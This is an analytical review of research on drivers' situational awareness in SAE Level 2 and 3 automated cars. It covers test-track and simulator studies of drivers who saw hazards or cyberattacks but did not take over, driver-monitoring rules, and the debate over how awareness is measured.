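Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, used a driving simulator to test how explanations from the car affect situational awareness and takeover performance. Participants used SAE Level 3 automation, and each experienced more than one level of reliability. The type of attack, and whether the car gave an explanation, varied between groups. In the preliminary results, the benefit of explanations "appeared to vary by attack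 type". Aiping Xiong, one of the survey's three authors, also worked on this experiment.

They presented the work as a poster in August 2025. The published abstract does not include the number of participants, awareness scores, takeover times or the attacks for which explanations helped. No full paper appears to have followed by December 2026. A difference between attack types is also harder to establish than an average benefit. With two attack types and four equal groups, it takes four times as many participants to estimate the difference between the two benefits as precisely as their average. The preliminary pattern could easily change with more data.

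Another simulator experiment, *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), compared a basic display with an explanatory one among 64 drivers using SAE Level 3 automation. The explanatory display did not significantly shorten takeover times, but it could still have helped drivers understand why they needed to take over.

Experimenters know where they have placed a tampered sign, so they can write an accurate explanation for the simulated car to display. A real car could give the same explanation only if its software had detected the tampering, or at least a conflict, such as one between the camera image and a map that shows a stop sign at the junction. A car that can detect such problems could also slow down or issue a takeover request.

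## Drivers who noticed a problem and did not take over

Some drivers see a danger, know roughly what it is, and still leave the car to deal with it. Researchers have recorded this on a test track in Sweden and in a simulator in Colorado. A driver can also misjudge the problem, for example by mistaking a steering fault for black ice, and still take over in time.

### A bag in the lane

Trent Victor and colleagues first reported the Swedish experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used video of 76 of the participants to work out when each reacted.

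The participants supervised a Volvo XC90 from the driver's seat for 30 minutes near Gothenburg while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers simulated the automation with the help of a safety driver in the back seat (the Wizard of Oz method). They told participants to supervise the car continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and gave examples of things it could not handle, such as potholes and objects in the lane. Sixty participants received these instructions in classroom training and the other 16 in writing.

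A researcher in the back seat in effect did the job of the eye and hand monitoring in a production car. The researcher watched each driver on video and sent a reminder to the dashboard if the driver looked away repeatedly or for too long. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and received another reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

At the end of the drive, a garbage bag or an inflatable car lay in the lane. Drivers could first see it as they came over a crest, about 206 metres or 11 seconds away. The car in front then hid it for about five seconds, until it swerved and revealed the object about 60 metres or 3 seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake, steer or give a warning.

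Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object.

| Condition | Drivers | Hit the object | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 46 | 12 | 26% |
| Inflatable car | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Garbage bag | 46 | 13 | 28% |

In the last two seconds, 75 of the 76 drivers watched the road continuously. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel, 28 were doing so as they approached the crest, so at least seven of the nine in that group who crashed had begun the approach with their hands on the wheel. Holding the wheel made no clear difference to the crash rate, but the groups were too small to rule out a sizeable effect. By a rough calculation, the effect of the requirement could range from 17 fewer drivers crashing in every 100 to 25 more.

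### What the drivers had expected

Afterwards, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them that it might not. 77 per cent said that they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late. In Endsley's terms, most of them had perceived the object but failed at projection. They expected the car to brake or steer around the object, and had almost reached it by the time they learned otherwise.

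The video supports this account. After the event, each driver rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it, and Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 26 who reported low trust with the 46 who reported high trust. The table shows the median time left before the car reached the object.

| Reaction | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
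| Start of steering | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers began to steer 0.8 seconds later, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. Seven of them had no hand on the wheel when the car hit the object, ten never steered, and none braked.

The trust ratings are not fully reliable, because drivers gave them after hitting or missing the object, and a driver who has just hit it has good reason to say they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the outcome may have influenced the answers, and treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association. Drivers' reports of what they had expected have the same weakness.

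Trust also can't fully explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. They tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, though the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. Just before the object first came into view, about 70 per cent of the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road, compared with 86 per cent of the others. Some of the drivers who crashed may therefore have seen the object slightly late and then delayed further because they expected the car to act.

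### Acting now or waiting for evidence

A driver who sees a bag in the lane can take over at once or wait to see what the car does. Waiting is not obviously foolish. Sharp braking may surprise the traffic behind, and grabbing the wheel interrupts a system that may have been about to steer around the bag. Suppose that the driver thinks the car will fail with probability *f*, and that a driver who waits for proof of the failure will then be too late with probability *q*. If a crash costs *L* and taking over at once costs *c*, waiting looks better, roughly, as long as

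*f* × *q* × *L* < *c*

If a crash is a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, and drivers who wait during a real failure take over too late one time in five, waiting looks better when the driver thinks the chance of a failure is below 1 in 200.

A long run of faultless driving makes it easy to arrive at such a low figure. A simple rule for estimating the chance of a first failure after *n* successes is

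*f* = 1 / (*n* + 2)

This gives 1 in 12 after ten successes, so the driver should act, but 1 in 302 after 300, when waiting seems sensible. A driver could count 300 successes in half an hour on the test track by counting one every six seconds, each time the car kept its lane or its distance from the car ahead.

Those 300 successes were all in following another vehicle. The car had never shown that it could avoid an object in its lane, so for objects *n* was zero and the rule gives a one in two chance of failure. The instructions suggested that the chance was even higher. Drivers will wait if they count the whole drive as evidence, but will take over if they count only encounters with objects.

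The chance of being too late also rises quickly during the wait. At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, full braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 24 metres. Drivers on the test track therefore had a little under two seconds, from 60 metres down to 24, in which to start braking and still stop short. They could leave steering until later. Moving 2 metres sideways at 4 metres per second squared takes

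*t* = √(2 × 2 / 4) = 1 second

so the typical high-trust driver, who began to steer with 1.1 seconds left, was close to the limit.

Meanwhile, the clearest evidence comes last. An object of width *W* at distance *D* seems to swell as the car approaches at speed *v*, and the angle it fills in the driver's view grows at a rate of about

*r* = *Wv* / *D*²

The visual angle of a car 1.8 metres wide grows by about half a degree per second at 60 metres and 5 degrees per second at 20 metres. By the time the driver can see that the object is approaching fast, braking can no longer prevent the collision.

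Pipkorn and colleagues explain why drivers waited using a theory of driving that Engström, Bärgman and colleagues set out in *Great expectations*. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts upcoming sensory input and responds when the prediction is wrong. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects the object ahead to look larger for a while first, so its early growth matches the prediction and prompts no action. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) had found something similar in a simulator. When the vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed without warning, drivers who had been using it braked later than drivers who had been using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic.

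The theory explains the late responses well, but it explains less well why the 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers had kept predicting the movements of the car in front, while the others had followed the drive only in a general way. This is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing who had crashed, and the experiment did not independently measure what each driver was predicting.

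### Four attacks in Colorado

Aliebrahimi (2022), in *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, put 20 people in a simulated SAE Level 2 car travelling at 55 miles per hour on a straight urban road. Each person completed four drives of about four minutes in random order, with a different cyberattack in the last minute of each drive. Participants knew they had to monitor the road and take over if needed, but not that the experiment was about hacking.

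In one drive, a bright light repeatedly covered the windscreen for five seconds at a time, blinding the driver and the car's sensors. After about half a minute, the car would hit a road worker unless the driver stopped it. In another, stickers on a stop sign kept the car from recognising it. The third attack made the instrument panel repeatedly go black and come back on. In the fourth, the traffic lights at a busy junction switched between red and green every two seconds.

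After each drive, participants answered four SAGAT questions, one of which tested whether they had noticed the attack. Aliebrahimi counted a complete stop as the safest response to all four attacks.

| Attack | Noticed it | Stopped | Noticed it and did not stop | Average SAGAT score, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 19 | 13 | 7 | 2.55 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 | 10 | 8 | 1.60 |
| Instrument panel | 19 | 0 | 19 | 2.05 |
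| Traffic lights | 19 | 14 | 6 | 1.70 |

Participants noticed the attack in 72 of the 80 drives. They stopped in 37 drives, braked without stopping in eight, and changed lanes in one. In the other 34 they did nothing, which led to nine crashes. Five of the people who stopped had not noticed the attack.

The finding that only about half the drivers took over comes from these totals, but the instrument-panel drive strongly affects them. Nobody took over in that drive, so it accounts for 20 of the 34 cases in which participants did nothing. In the other three drives, participants responded in some way in 46 of 60 cases (77 per cent) and did nothing in 14, which is still a worrying number but far less than half.

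The gap between noticing a problem and intervening was clearest with the bright light. Seven people knew that a light was blinding them but let the car keep driving along a road they could not see. Aliebrahimi attributes this to excessive trust in the automation. Drivers on the Swedish track could at least watch for signs that the car was not going to brake, whereas these seven could have done so only between flashes.

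The stop sign attack shows that drivers can notice an attack without noticing its effect on the car, or the reverse. Of the 15 people who noticed the stickers, seven stopped. Of the five who did not notice them, three stopped, according to Aliebrahimi because they saw that the car was not going to. A driver who assumes the car can recognise the sign as well as they can may see no threat in the stickers, but a driver who sees the car fail to slow down does not need to know why in order to respond. The question about the attack was also multiple choice and listed a "physical change of stop sign" among the answers, which may have prompted a few people to remember stickers they had barely noticed.

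The overall SAGAT scores do little to predict who would act. The traffic lights had the second-lowest average score but the most stops, while the instrument panel had a higher score and no stops. Some questions were about details a driver can forget without any effect on safety, such as the colour of the vehicle behind or the type of the last parked vehicle. Participants who knew more about cybersecurity tended to score higher in some drives, and Aliebrahimi recommends teaching drivers about it, but the analysis did not test whether those participants were also more likely to stop.

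In Colorado, the car had driven faultlessly for only about three minutes before each attack, so people's trust in it cannot have come from a long record of success. They had heard that the simulator represented automation already on the market and may have arrived with a high opinion of such automation, which would give them a low *f* from the start.

### Other reasons for not taking over

Some drivers may have been slow to react. In Paula and colleagues' simulated bend, where most drivers had their hands off the wheel, steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. A driver on the Swedish track who reacted that fast once the object was uncovered would have begun to steer with roughly 1.3 to 1.8 seconds left. The typical high-trust driver began only a little later, so slow reactions could account for some of the late steering. Automation may also make the steering itself worse because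 the driver's gaze no longer guides the hands while the car steers, as *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes.

Slow responses do not explain why ten drivers never steered. The time needed to return the hands to the wheel does not explain it either, because drivers who were required to hold the wheel began to steer no earlier than those who were not.

Unclear instructions explain the failure to take over better in the Colorado study than in the Swedish one. "Take over if needed" leaves the driver to decide what counts as need, and a blinking panel or a strange light is a borderline case for someone with two minutes of practice. Peterman, in *Take the wheel or let the car drive autonomously?*, a Colorado State University article about the study, reports that some participants did not respond because they hardly knew that such attacks were possible. Some thought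 the car was faulty, although that would be all the more reason to take over. In another simulator experiment, *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, drivers trained to handle cyberattacks looked at the critical information more often and controlled the car more steadily than drivers who had received a placebo course. Such knowledge seems to help, but the Swedish drivers had been told beforehand that objects in the lane were their responsibility, and more than a quarter of them still hit one.

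It is harder to rule out that drivers did not take over because the stakes were low. A crash in a simulator is harmless, and even on the test track the obstacle was soft, there was no other traffic, and a safety driver sat in the back. Participants may have assumed that the researchers would not let them come to harm. That assumption would produce the observed behaviour and perhaps the same answer afterwards, since a driver who expects somebody to step in might well say that they expected "the automation" to. The comparison between the two objects counts slightly against this explanation. If drivers had been considering whether a collision would matter, they should have hit the bag more often than the car, but they hit the two about equally often. However, in the groups with identical training, five of 30 drivers made no attempt to steer around the bag and only one of 30 failed to steer around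 the car, so a few people may have decided that they did not need to avoid a bag.

Doing nothing may have been the right response to the instrument panel attack. The attack did not affect the steering, the brakes or the view of the road, and stopping abruptly on a 55 mph road creates a hazard. In an earlier study that Aliebrahimi cites, half of the drivers pulled over when a check-engine light came on, but a warning light at least indicates that something is wrong with the car. However, the panel shows the speed and whether the automation is on. A cautious driver who kept losing that information might have taken the wheel and carried on driving, but nobody did. The 20 drivers seem to have judged that a dark display was not an emergency, which is little evidence of whether they would have intervened in one.

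That defence does not apply to the drivers who hit the inflatable car or let a blinded car drive on, because they plainly needed to take over.

### What eye and hand monitoring misses

Many cars with SAE Level 2 automation check that the driver is looking at the road or holding the wheel. This guards against drivers who are not watching at all, like the operator of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. These checks cannot detect that a driver who is watching a hazard is waiting for the car to brake. On the Swedish track, several of the drivers who crashed would have passed a check of their eyes and hands in the final seconds.

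The newest rules for such monitors rely mainly on the driver's eyes. UN Regulation No. 171, which governs new approvals in countries that apply it, requires the car to use the driver's gaze to detect whether they are visually engaged, and lets an engaged driver take their hands off the wheel. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues built a monitor of this kind into a simulator at the Technical University of Munich (*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 2026). It warned drivers who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a time, or for 10 seconds in total within any 30. After a single long glance away, looking back at the road for a fifth of a second cancelled the warning.

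The 45 participants each made five 25-minute commutes through a simulated city over about ten days. For 22 of them, the car drove without fault. For the other 23, it announced five system limits in every drive, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain, and handed over control with four seconds' notice. Near the end of the last drive, the car failed without warning for all participants. It did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it, while the display showed that the automation was on. A car travelling at the local speed limit of 30 km/h would reach the barrier 5.8 seconds after passing the sign.

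| Outcome | No announced limits | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened before the sign | 3 | 8 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Nkusi and colleagues conclude that driver monitoring of this standard may not be enough to keep city driving safe. Their results support that conclusion, but they don't establish that drivers looked at the barrier and waited. The paper does not report where drivers were looking during the failure, and a driver could miss most of the approach during a five-second glance away from the road, which the monitor allows. The three collisions could be failures of perception, of projection, or both.

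The experiment gives better evidence on how a faultless record affects drivers. Drivers who never met a limit had ridden for almost two hours without a fault before the barrier, and they trusted the car clearly more before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. They also reacted to the failure later than the group that had met limits. Nkusi and colleagues say the announced limits kept trust in check. However, the difference between the groups may partly reflect who was recruited, because the researchers ran them months apart without random assignment, and the group that met limits already trusted the car less before its first drive.

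Drivers' past behaviour may be more useful to a monitor than the current direction of their eyes. Researchers who analysed the half-hour before the Swedish crashes found that 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. Slow responses to the reminders and an unusually fixed gaze were also associated with a higher risk of crashing. A monitor that kept such a history could identify some drivers before anything went wrong, but its usefulness would depend on how many false alarms it gave. Seventy per cent of the 21 drivers who crashed is about 15. If 30 per cent of the 55 who avoided the object had shown the same pattern, the monitor would also have flagged about 16 of them, and more than half of its warnings would have gone to drivers who did not crash.

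Better eye monitoring could still help with drivers who do look away. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speeds. According to Collision Repair Mag, the investigators found that both drivers had probably been distracted and had relied too much on the automation, and that Ford's monitoring had not dealt effectively with distraction. The NTSB has called for monitoring that detects distraction better.

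Checking whether drivers are holding the wheel can also help. Pipkorn and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to steering failures, because a driver who is holding the wheel may resist by reflex when the car suddenly steers the wrong way. They cite Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), who found that drivers caught more lane drifts that came without a warning when the car made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road.

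None of these measures corrects the expectation that the car will act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest designing cars so that drivers trust them less, though not so little that they switch the system off. For example, the car could keep its lane less precisely, so that the driver has to steer more often. But manufacturers have little reason to sell a car that drives worse than it could, and a car that wanders may cause accidents. Nkusi and colleagues would rather have the car warn readily of situations it might not manage. The Volvo could not have warned about the bag, which it could not detect, but a car might detect that the vehicle ahead has swerved and alert the driver then.

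## Rated awareness against measured awareness

Asking drivers how aware they were is the easiest way to measure situational awareness, but people supervising an automated car can rate themselves highly and still react late to hazards. George Nasser, Ben Morrison and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia found this in a simulator study published in *Applied Ergonomics*. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports that participants drove about six kilometres, by hand or with automation, and rated their own awareness. They gave higher ratings with the automation on, but the car travelled further before they reacted to a hazard.

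Some hazards were foreseeable, such as a vehicle with its indicators on, which gave the driver time to project that it would turn or pull out. Others came as a surprise, such as a pedestrian who emerged from behind a sign, and the driver had nothing to project from. Drivers reacted later to both kinds of hazard, so poor projection alone cannot explain the delay.

Distance also depends on speed. A driver who takes one second to react covers 14 metres at 50 km/h and 11 metres at 40 km/h. Unless speeds were the same in both modes, part of the difference could come from people slowing down when they drove manually. That would still be a sign of awareness, because a driver who slows down for an indicator has already noticed it.

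Nasser's explanation is that drivers trust the car more as the drive goes on, monitor it less, and form an inaccurate mental model of what it does.

### An earlier experiment in Leeds

Late reactions had been reported before. In *Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?* (Merat and Jamson, 2009), 39 people drove a simulated urban road for about 40 minutes. They drove half of it manually. In the other half, the car steered, kept to 40 mph and stayed two seconds behind the car in front, while the participants supervised with their hands and feet off the controls.

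Three times in each half, the car in front braked at 6 metres per second squared because a vehicle pulled out ahead of it, an oncoming vehicle turned across its path, or a traffic light changed to red. The automation could brake at only about 2.5 metres per second squared, so the driver had to step in. An alarm sounded when the car needed more braking than the automation could provide.

Drivers could see each event developing for about three seconds before the brake lights ahead came on. Merat and Jamson used this to measure what they called anticipation,

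*A* = *t*(driver brakes) − *t*(brake lights ahead)

which is negative for a driver who brakes first. The average was 0.4 seconds by hand and 1.89 seconds with the automation, and a car at 40 mph covers 27 metres in the difference. The shortest time gap to the car in front fell from 2.54 to 1.60 seconds.

This measure can capture projection, which few behavioural measures do. At the traffic lights, *A* averaged only 0.04 seconds across the two halves and was lower when people drove by hand than when they used the automation. People driving by hand must therefore typically have braked before the car in front did, presumably because they saw the amber light and knew what would follow.

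A high value of *A* is harder to interpret. When a vehicle pulled out, 37 of the 39 supervising drivers braked only after the alarm, and 20 did so at the traffic lights. Some may not have noticed the danger, while others may have seen it and left the car to deal with it, as many drivers on the Swedish test track did. Merat and Jamson accept that trust could explain the delay. All of the drivers also had to move a foot back to the pedals. Because the experiment defined awareness as a quick response, it could not distinguish drivers who had missed the danger from those who were waiting for the car to act.

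*How Do Drivers Behave in a Highly Automated Car?*, Merat and Jamson's second report on the same experiment, gives the drivers' own opinions. Just over half of the 38 who answered a questionnaire thought they drove better with the system, but only three thought it helped them react more quickly to dangerous situations. The rest were right to doubt this, so drivers do not overrate themselves on every question. They may think of the comfort of the automated half when asked about driving in general, and of the alarm when asked about dangerous situations.

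### Why a driver's own rating can fail

A driver cannot count what went unnoticed. Suppose that a stretch of road contains *N* things that matter and the driver notices *n* of them. The driver's true score for perception is *n*/*N*, but the driver does not know *N*. They can only guess how many things they missed, *m*, and rate themselves at

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

A manual driver who notices eight things out of ten, and suspects that they missed two, would correctly rate their awareness at 80 per cent. Someone supervising the automation who notices only six, but doesn't suspect that they missed any, would rate their awareness at 100 per cent when it is actually 60.

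Manual driving also shows drivers some of what they missed. A driver who overlooks a bend has to correct the steering, and one who overlooks a slowing car has to brake hard. A driver supervising automation notices less, and may never learn that they overlooked anything because the automation handles most such moments smoothly.

Low effort can raise a rating too. The SART scale subtracts the demands of the situation from the driver's score, and automation reduces those demands. Suppose a driver scores 15 for understanding and 20 for the supply of attention. If they rate the demands of driving by hand at 15, their rated awareness is 15 − (15 − 20) = 20. If automation lowers the demands to 9 and changes nothing else, their rated awareness rises to 26, although they understand the road no better.

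*When is more actually better?*, by de Zwart, Jansen and colleagues, cites Endsley for the claim that self-ratings follow people's confidence in what they know and do not correlate with objective measures of awareness. Endsley has a stake in this claim, since she co-wrote the paper and devised SAGAT, the main alternative to self-rating, but the Macquarie result also supports it. Researchers could still use self-ratings to compare the two modes if drivers merely overrated themselves in both, but the Macquarie drivers rated their awareness higher in the mode in which they reacted worse.

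The drivers may have correctly rated a different aspect of awareness from the one measured. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla users reported being more aware with Autopilot on because they could watch more of their surroundings. A driver who no longer has to hold the lane has time to look at side roads and mirrors, and may truthfully report seeing more but still be slow to brake for the car in front. The researchers did not ask about Endsley's three levels separately, and they warn that over-reliance and fatigue may lower drivers' actual awareness even while their reported awareness rises.

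### How the evidence stands for SAE Level 2

The UK government's review, published in March 2026, concludes from 19 studies of attention and awareness that SAE Level 2 automation lowers awareness. Ten of the studies took place on real roads or test tracks. In a British simulator study, for example, drivers took longer to switch on the indicator before changing lanes, and in an American one they anticipated fewer hazards.

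The review also shows that results depend on whether drivers rate themselves or researchers measure them. Studies that timed responses or counted detected hazards found that vigilance suffered more with the automation on, but a study that asked drivers how alert they felt found no difference. In an on-road study of 16 people, those used to automation thought it reduced their mental workload and newcomers thought it changed nothing, but an objective measure of workload rose for both groups. Two studies found that drivers rated their understanding of the technology highly and then did badly when tested on its limits. A Chinese survey found that self-rated and tested knowledge broadly agreed, though its researchers were wary of comparing the two scores directly.

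Drivers' ratings sometimes indicated less engagement than other measures did. Several on-road studies, most of them using physiological or behavioural measures, found that drivers were as engaged when using automation as when driving without it. In other studies, drivers reported on questionnaires that they felt less engaged when using it. The choice of measure may not fully explain this difference, because the on-road participants were all new to the system and may have been watching it with interest. In another experiment, drivers of a hands-off system felt less attentive than drivers of a hands-on one. They also responded later and strayed further from their lane, so drivers can evidently sense some changes in their own attention.

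The conclusion about awareness is probably right, because it agrees with what most studies found about monitoring and hazard detection. But there is less direct evidence than the total of 19 studies implies, because the review names only a handful under situational awareness itself, and some of those infer it from behaviour. The drivers who were slow to indicate may have needed the extra time to work out what the traffic was doing, as the researchers suggest, or they may only have been less used to changing lanes with the system on. Only one of the review's 59 studies took place in the UK.

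### What SAGAT and eye trackers can reach

SAGAT covers all three of Endsley's levels. It also avoids the problem of the unknown *N*, because the researcher decides what the driver should know.

De Zwart and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley in which SAGAT scores had an average correlation of 0.46 with performance. The average was 0.41 for SPAM, a related method that asks its questions without stopping the task. Squaring these correlations shows that SAGAT scores share 21 per cent of their variation with performance, and SPAM scores share 17 per cent.

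Those averages may be too high. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues objected in 2020 that the analysis had included only statistically significant correlations. In a study of 20 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the usual threshold. If an analyst leaves out the smaller ones, the average will be large whatever the true relationship is. The analysis also combined driving with aviation, submarines and process control. Morrison, of the Macquarie team, points out that a pilot may have several minutes to diagnose a problem, while a driver has seconds. A driver with excellent awareness therefore has less opportunity to use it.

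Driving studies have produced mixed results. De Zwart and colleagues list several simulator studies in which more aware drivers committed fewer violations or had fewer crashes. Lu, Happee and de Winter, who studied drivers resuming control, found only low to moderate correlations between measures of awareness and correct decisions. In the Colorado cyberattack experiment, the attack that produced the most stops had one of the lowest average SAGAT scores.

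A weak correlation may be due to the questions. Researchers sometimes ask about things with no bearing on safety, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, partly so that the relevant questions do not give away what to look for. This does no harm if they leave those answers out of the score, but de Zwart and colleagues found that some studies do not separate them from the relevant ones. Other studies add the three levels of awareness together, so a driver who notices everything but foresees nothing can score the same as one who notices less but draws the right conclusion. SAGAT also tests what drivers remember once the screen goes blank, but they do not need to memorise a speed they can read off the dashboard.

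Nobody has established what score is safe. An experiment can show that drivers knew more with one design than with another, but a driver who answers 90 per cent of the questions correctly may still have missed the thing the car is about to hit. De Zwart and colleagues propose giving more weight to questions that matter more for safety. The weights would have to change with the situation, because a cyclist alongside matters much more when the car is about to turn.

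Eye tracking measures only perception, and does so incompletely. On the Swedish track, nearly all the drivers who crashed were watching the road at the end, so their gaze gave little sign of what they expected to happen. Researchers can add a memory test to find out whether people took in what they looked at. Jalal Eddine and colleagues did this with roadside billboards, but they describe even this combination as an indirect measure of where attention went.

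### Predicting awareness from the body

A carmaker cannot pause traffic to question a driver, so researchers have tried to estimate awareness from signals that sensors can record continuously. The most thorough attempt so far used pilots' tasks. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) took six kinds of measurement from 31 people as they managed radios, fuel pumps and an unreliable autopilot on a simulated flight: eye movements, heartbeat, breathing, sweating, the brain's electrical activity (EEG) and the oxygen in its blood (fNIRS).

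The simulation stopped twelve times in 24 minutes, and each time the participant answered six yes-or-no questions about each level. A perception question might be whether a pump was on, a comprehension question whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, and a projection question whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

The researchers trained a statistical model on four-fifths of the results and had it predict the rest. They measured its accuracy by

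*Q*² = 1 − Σ(*s* − *p*)² / Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²

where *s* is a person's actual score, *p* is the prediction and *s̄* is the average score. A model that always guesses the average gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. The table gives *Q*² for models that combined separate predictions from each sensor, and for the two most useful sensors alone.

| Level | All six sensors | Eye tracking and EEG | Eye tracking only | EEG only |
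|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Projection | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| All three combined | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

These results are real but modest. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the signals, *Q*² fell below zero. But a *Q*² of 0.41 means the typical error is only 23 per cent smaller than if the model always predicted the average (√(1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.77). The comprehension result is also fragile. A model that used all the signals at once, instead of combining predictions from each sensor, scored 0.00 for comprehension and 0.26 for projection.

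The test was also easier than real use in a car would be. Every participant contributed to the training data, so the model never had to assess someone new. The researchers also averaged each score over three consecutive stops to reduce noise, so a score held back for testing shared many of its questions with scores used in training. Shuffling the scores would not reveal any advantage from this overlap, because shuffling breaks up their sequence.

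Smith and colleagues say their models may not yet be useful for intervening in real time. EEG, one of the two most useful sensors, takes a long time to fit and is easily disturbed by movement. Eye tracking is already practical in cars, but on its own it reduced the typical error for projection by only about 12 per cent. In a driving task, Festa, Bracken and colleagues (2024) found that both kinds of brain signal they measured were related to how well people predicted hazards (*EEG and fNIRS are associated with situation awareness (hazard) prediction*).

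Physiological signals can indicate all three levels of situational awareness only through a model trained to predict people's scores on a SAGAT-style test, so any flaws in the test carry over to the model.

### Whether the concept explains anything

Some critics think better measurement would not solve the problem. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who study safety and human error, argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that their field relies on everyday ideas with scientific-sounding names. Their main example was complacency, but the argument applies equally to situational awareness. For example, an investigator might conclude that a driver who hit a barrier in plain view had lost situational awareness, and cite only the crash as evidence. The investigator has then renamed the error without explaining it, and no crash could count against the theory. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted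 researchers to concentrate more on what people do and less on states of mind that can only be inferred.

Dekker added a moral objection in 2015. Saying that someone lost awareness means comparing what they knew with what the investigator learned afterwards, and this comparison easily turns into blame.

Endsley replied to her critics the same year, chiefly in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*. She argues that researchers can measure awareness directly and separately from performance. If SAGAT establishes what a driver knew before anything goes wrong, the claim that poor awareness makes errors more likely is falsifiable. She does not expect the link to be perfect, since decisions and luck also affect the outcome. As for blame, she regards a loss of awareness as a reason to ask what in the design or the circumstances caused it.

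The reply works for experiments that measure awareness and performance separately, but not for those that define one by the other. In Merat and Jamson's experiment, "drivers braked later" and "drivers were less aware" describe the same observation. Crash investigators usually have the same problem, because nobody questioned the driver beforehand. Independent evidence, such as a video of the driver looking at a phone, can still help them explain a crash, but the explanation then relies mostly on the phone use. Endsley's allowance for luck and bad decisions is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. A crash by one alert driver doesn't count against it, so the size of the correlation matters, and Bakdash and colleagues dispute the average of 0.46.

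Another common criticism is that the model treats its three levels as a fixed sequence, in which people first perceive, then comprehend and then project. Endsley replies that the levels are ascending but don't have to occur in that order. A driver who expects a car to emerge from behind a parked lorry will look for it, so projection directs perception. People also fill gaps in what they have seen with assumptions from their mental model. Three of the drivers in Colorado stopped at the altered sign without having noticed the stickers, because they saw that the car was not slowing down and foresaw that it would not stop.

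This answers the criticism and fits her original account, in which what people already understand determines where they look next. It also makes it harder to assign an error to one level, because an error that appears at one level may have begun at another. A driver who misses a stopped lorry has failed at perception, but may have looked away because they projected that the car would handle anything ahead.

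Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues, who developed the theory of distributed situation awareness, disagree with Endsley about who or what can be aware. They place awareness in the whole system of people and machines, each of which holds part of the information. *Distributed Situation Awareness and Vehicle Automation* applies this theory to cars and argues that designers must consider what human and non-human "agents" need to know and how they communicate. It acknowledges that the concept of situational awareness remains contentious. Clark (2020), in *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, similarly treats driving an automated car as a collaboration that depends on communication between the driver and the automation.

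Endsley objects that information in a machine is not awareness. A symbol on the dashboard does nothing for safety until somebody reads and understands it. Her work also covers teams, but treats team awareness as something the individual members have.

The dispute is partly about terminology, since both sides agree that the driver needs information from the car. The distributed view is more useful for finding where that information failed to reach the driver. In the faded-line example, the software had registered no fault, but it held data on which line it was following, and the driver had no way of seeing that data. An investigator who looked only at the driver might never ask why it wasn't shown. But a study of how information flows through the car cannot establish whether a particular driver understood it, so somebody still has to ask the driver.

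## Understanding a takeover request in SAE Level 3 driving

A driver who receives a takeover request in an SAE Level 3 car may not have been watching the road. Most people can put their hands on the wheel long before they have located the other vehicles, worked out why the car issued the request and judged what will happen next.

### Ten seconds' notice

The main international rules are in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and is in force in more than 50 countries. The regulation restricts these systems to roads such as motorways, where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026, *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*). The speed limit was originally 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment raised it to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes while bringing themselves to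 a safe stop.

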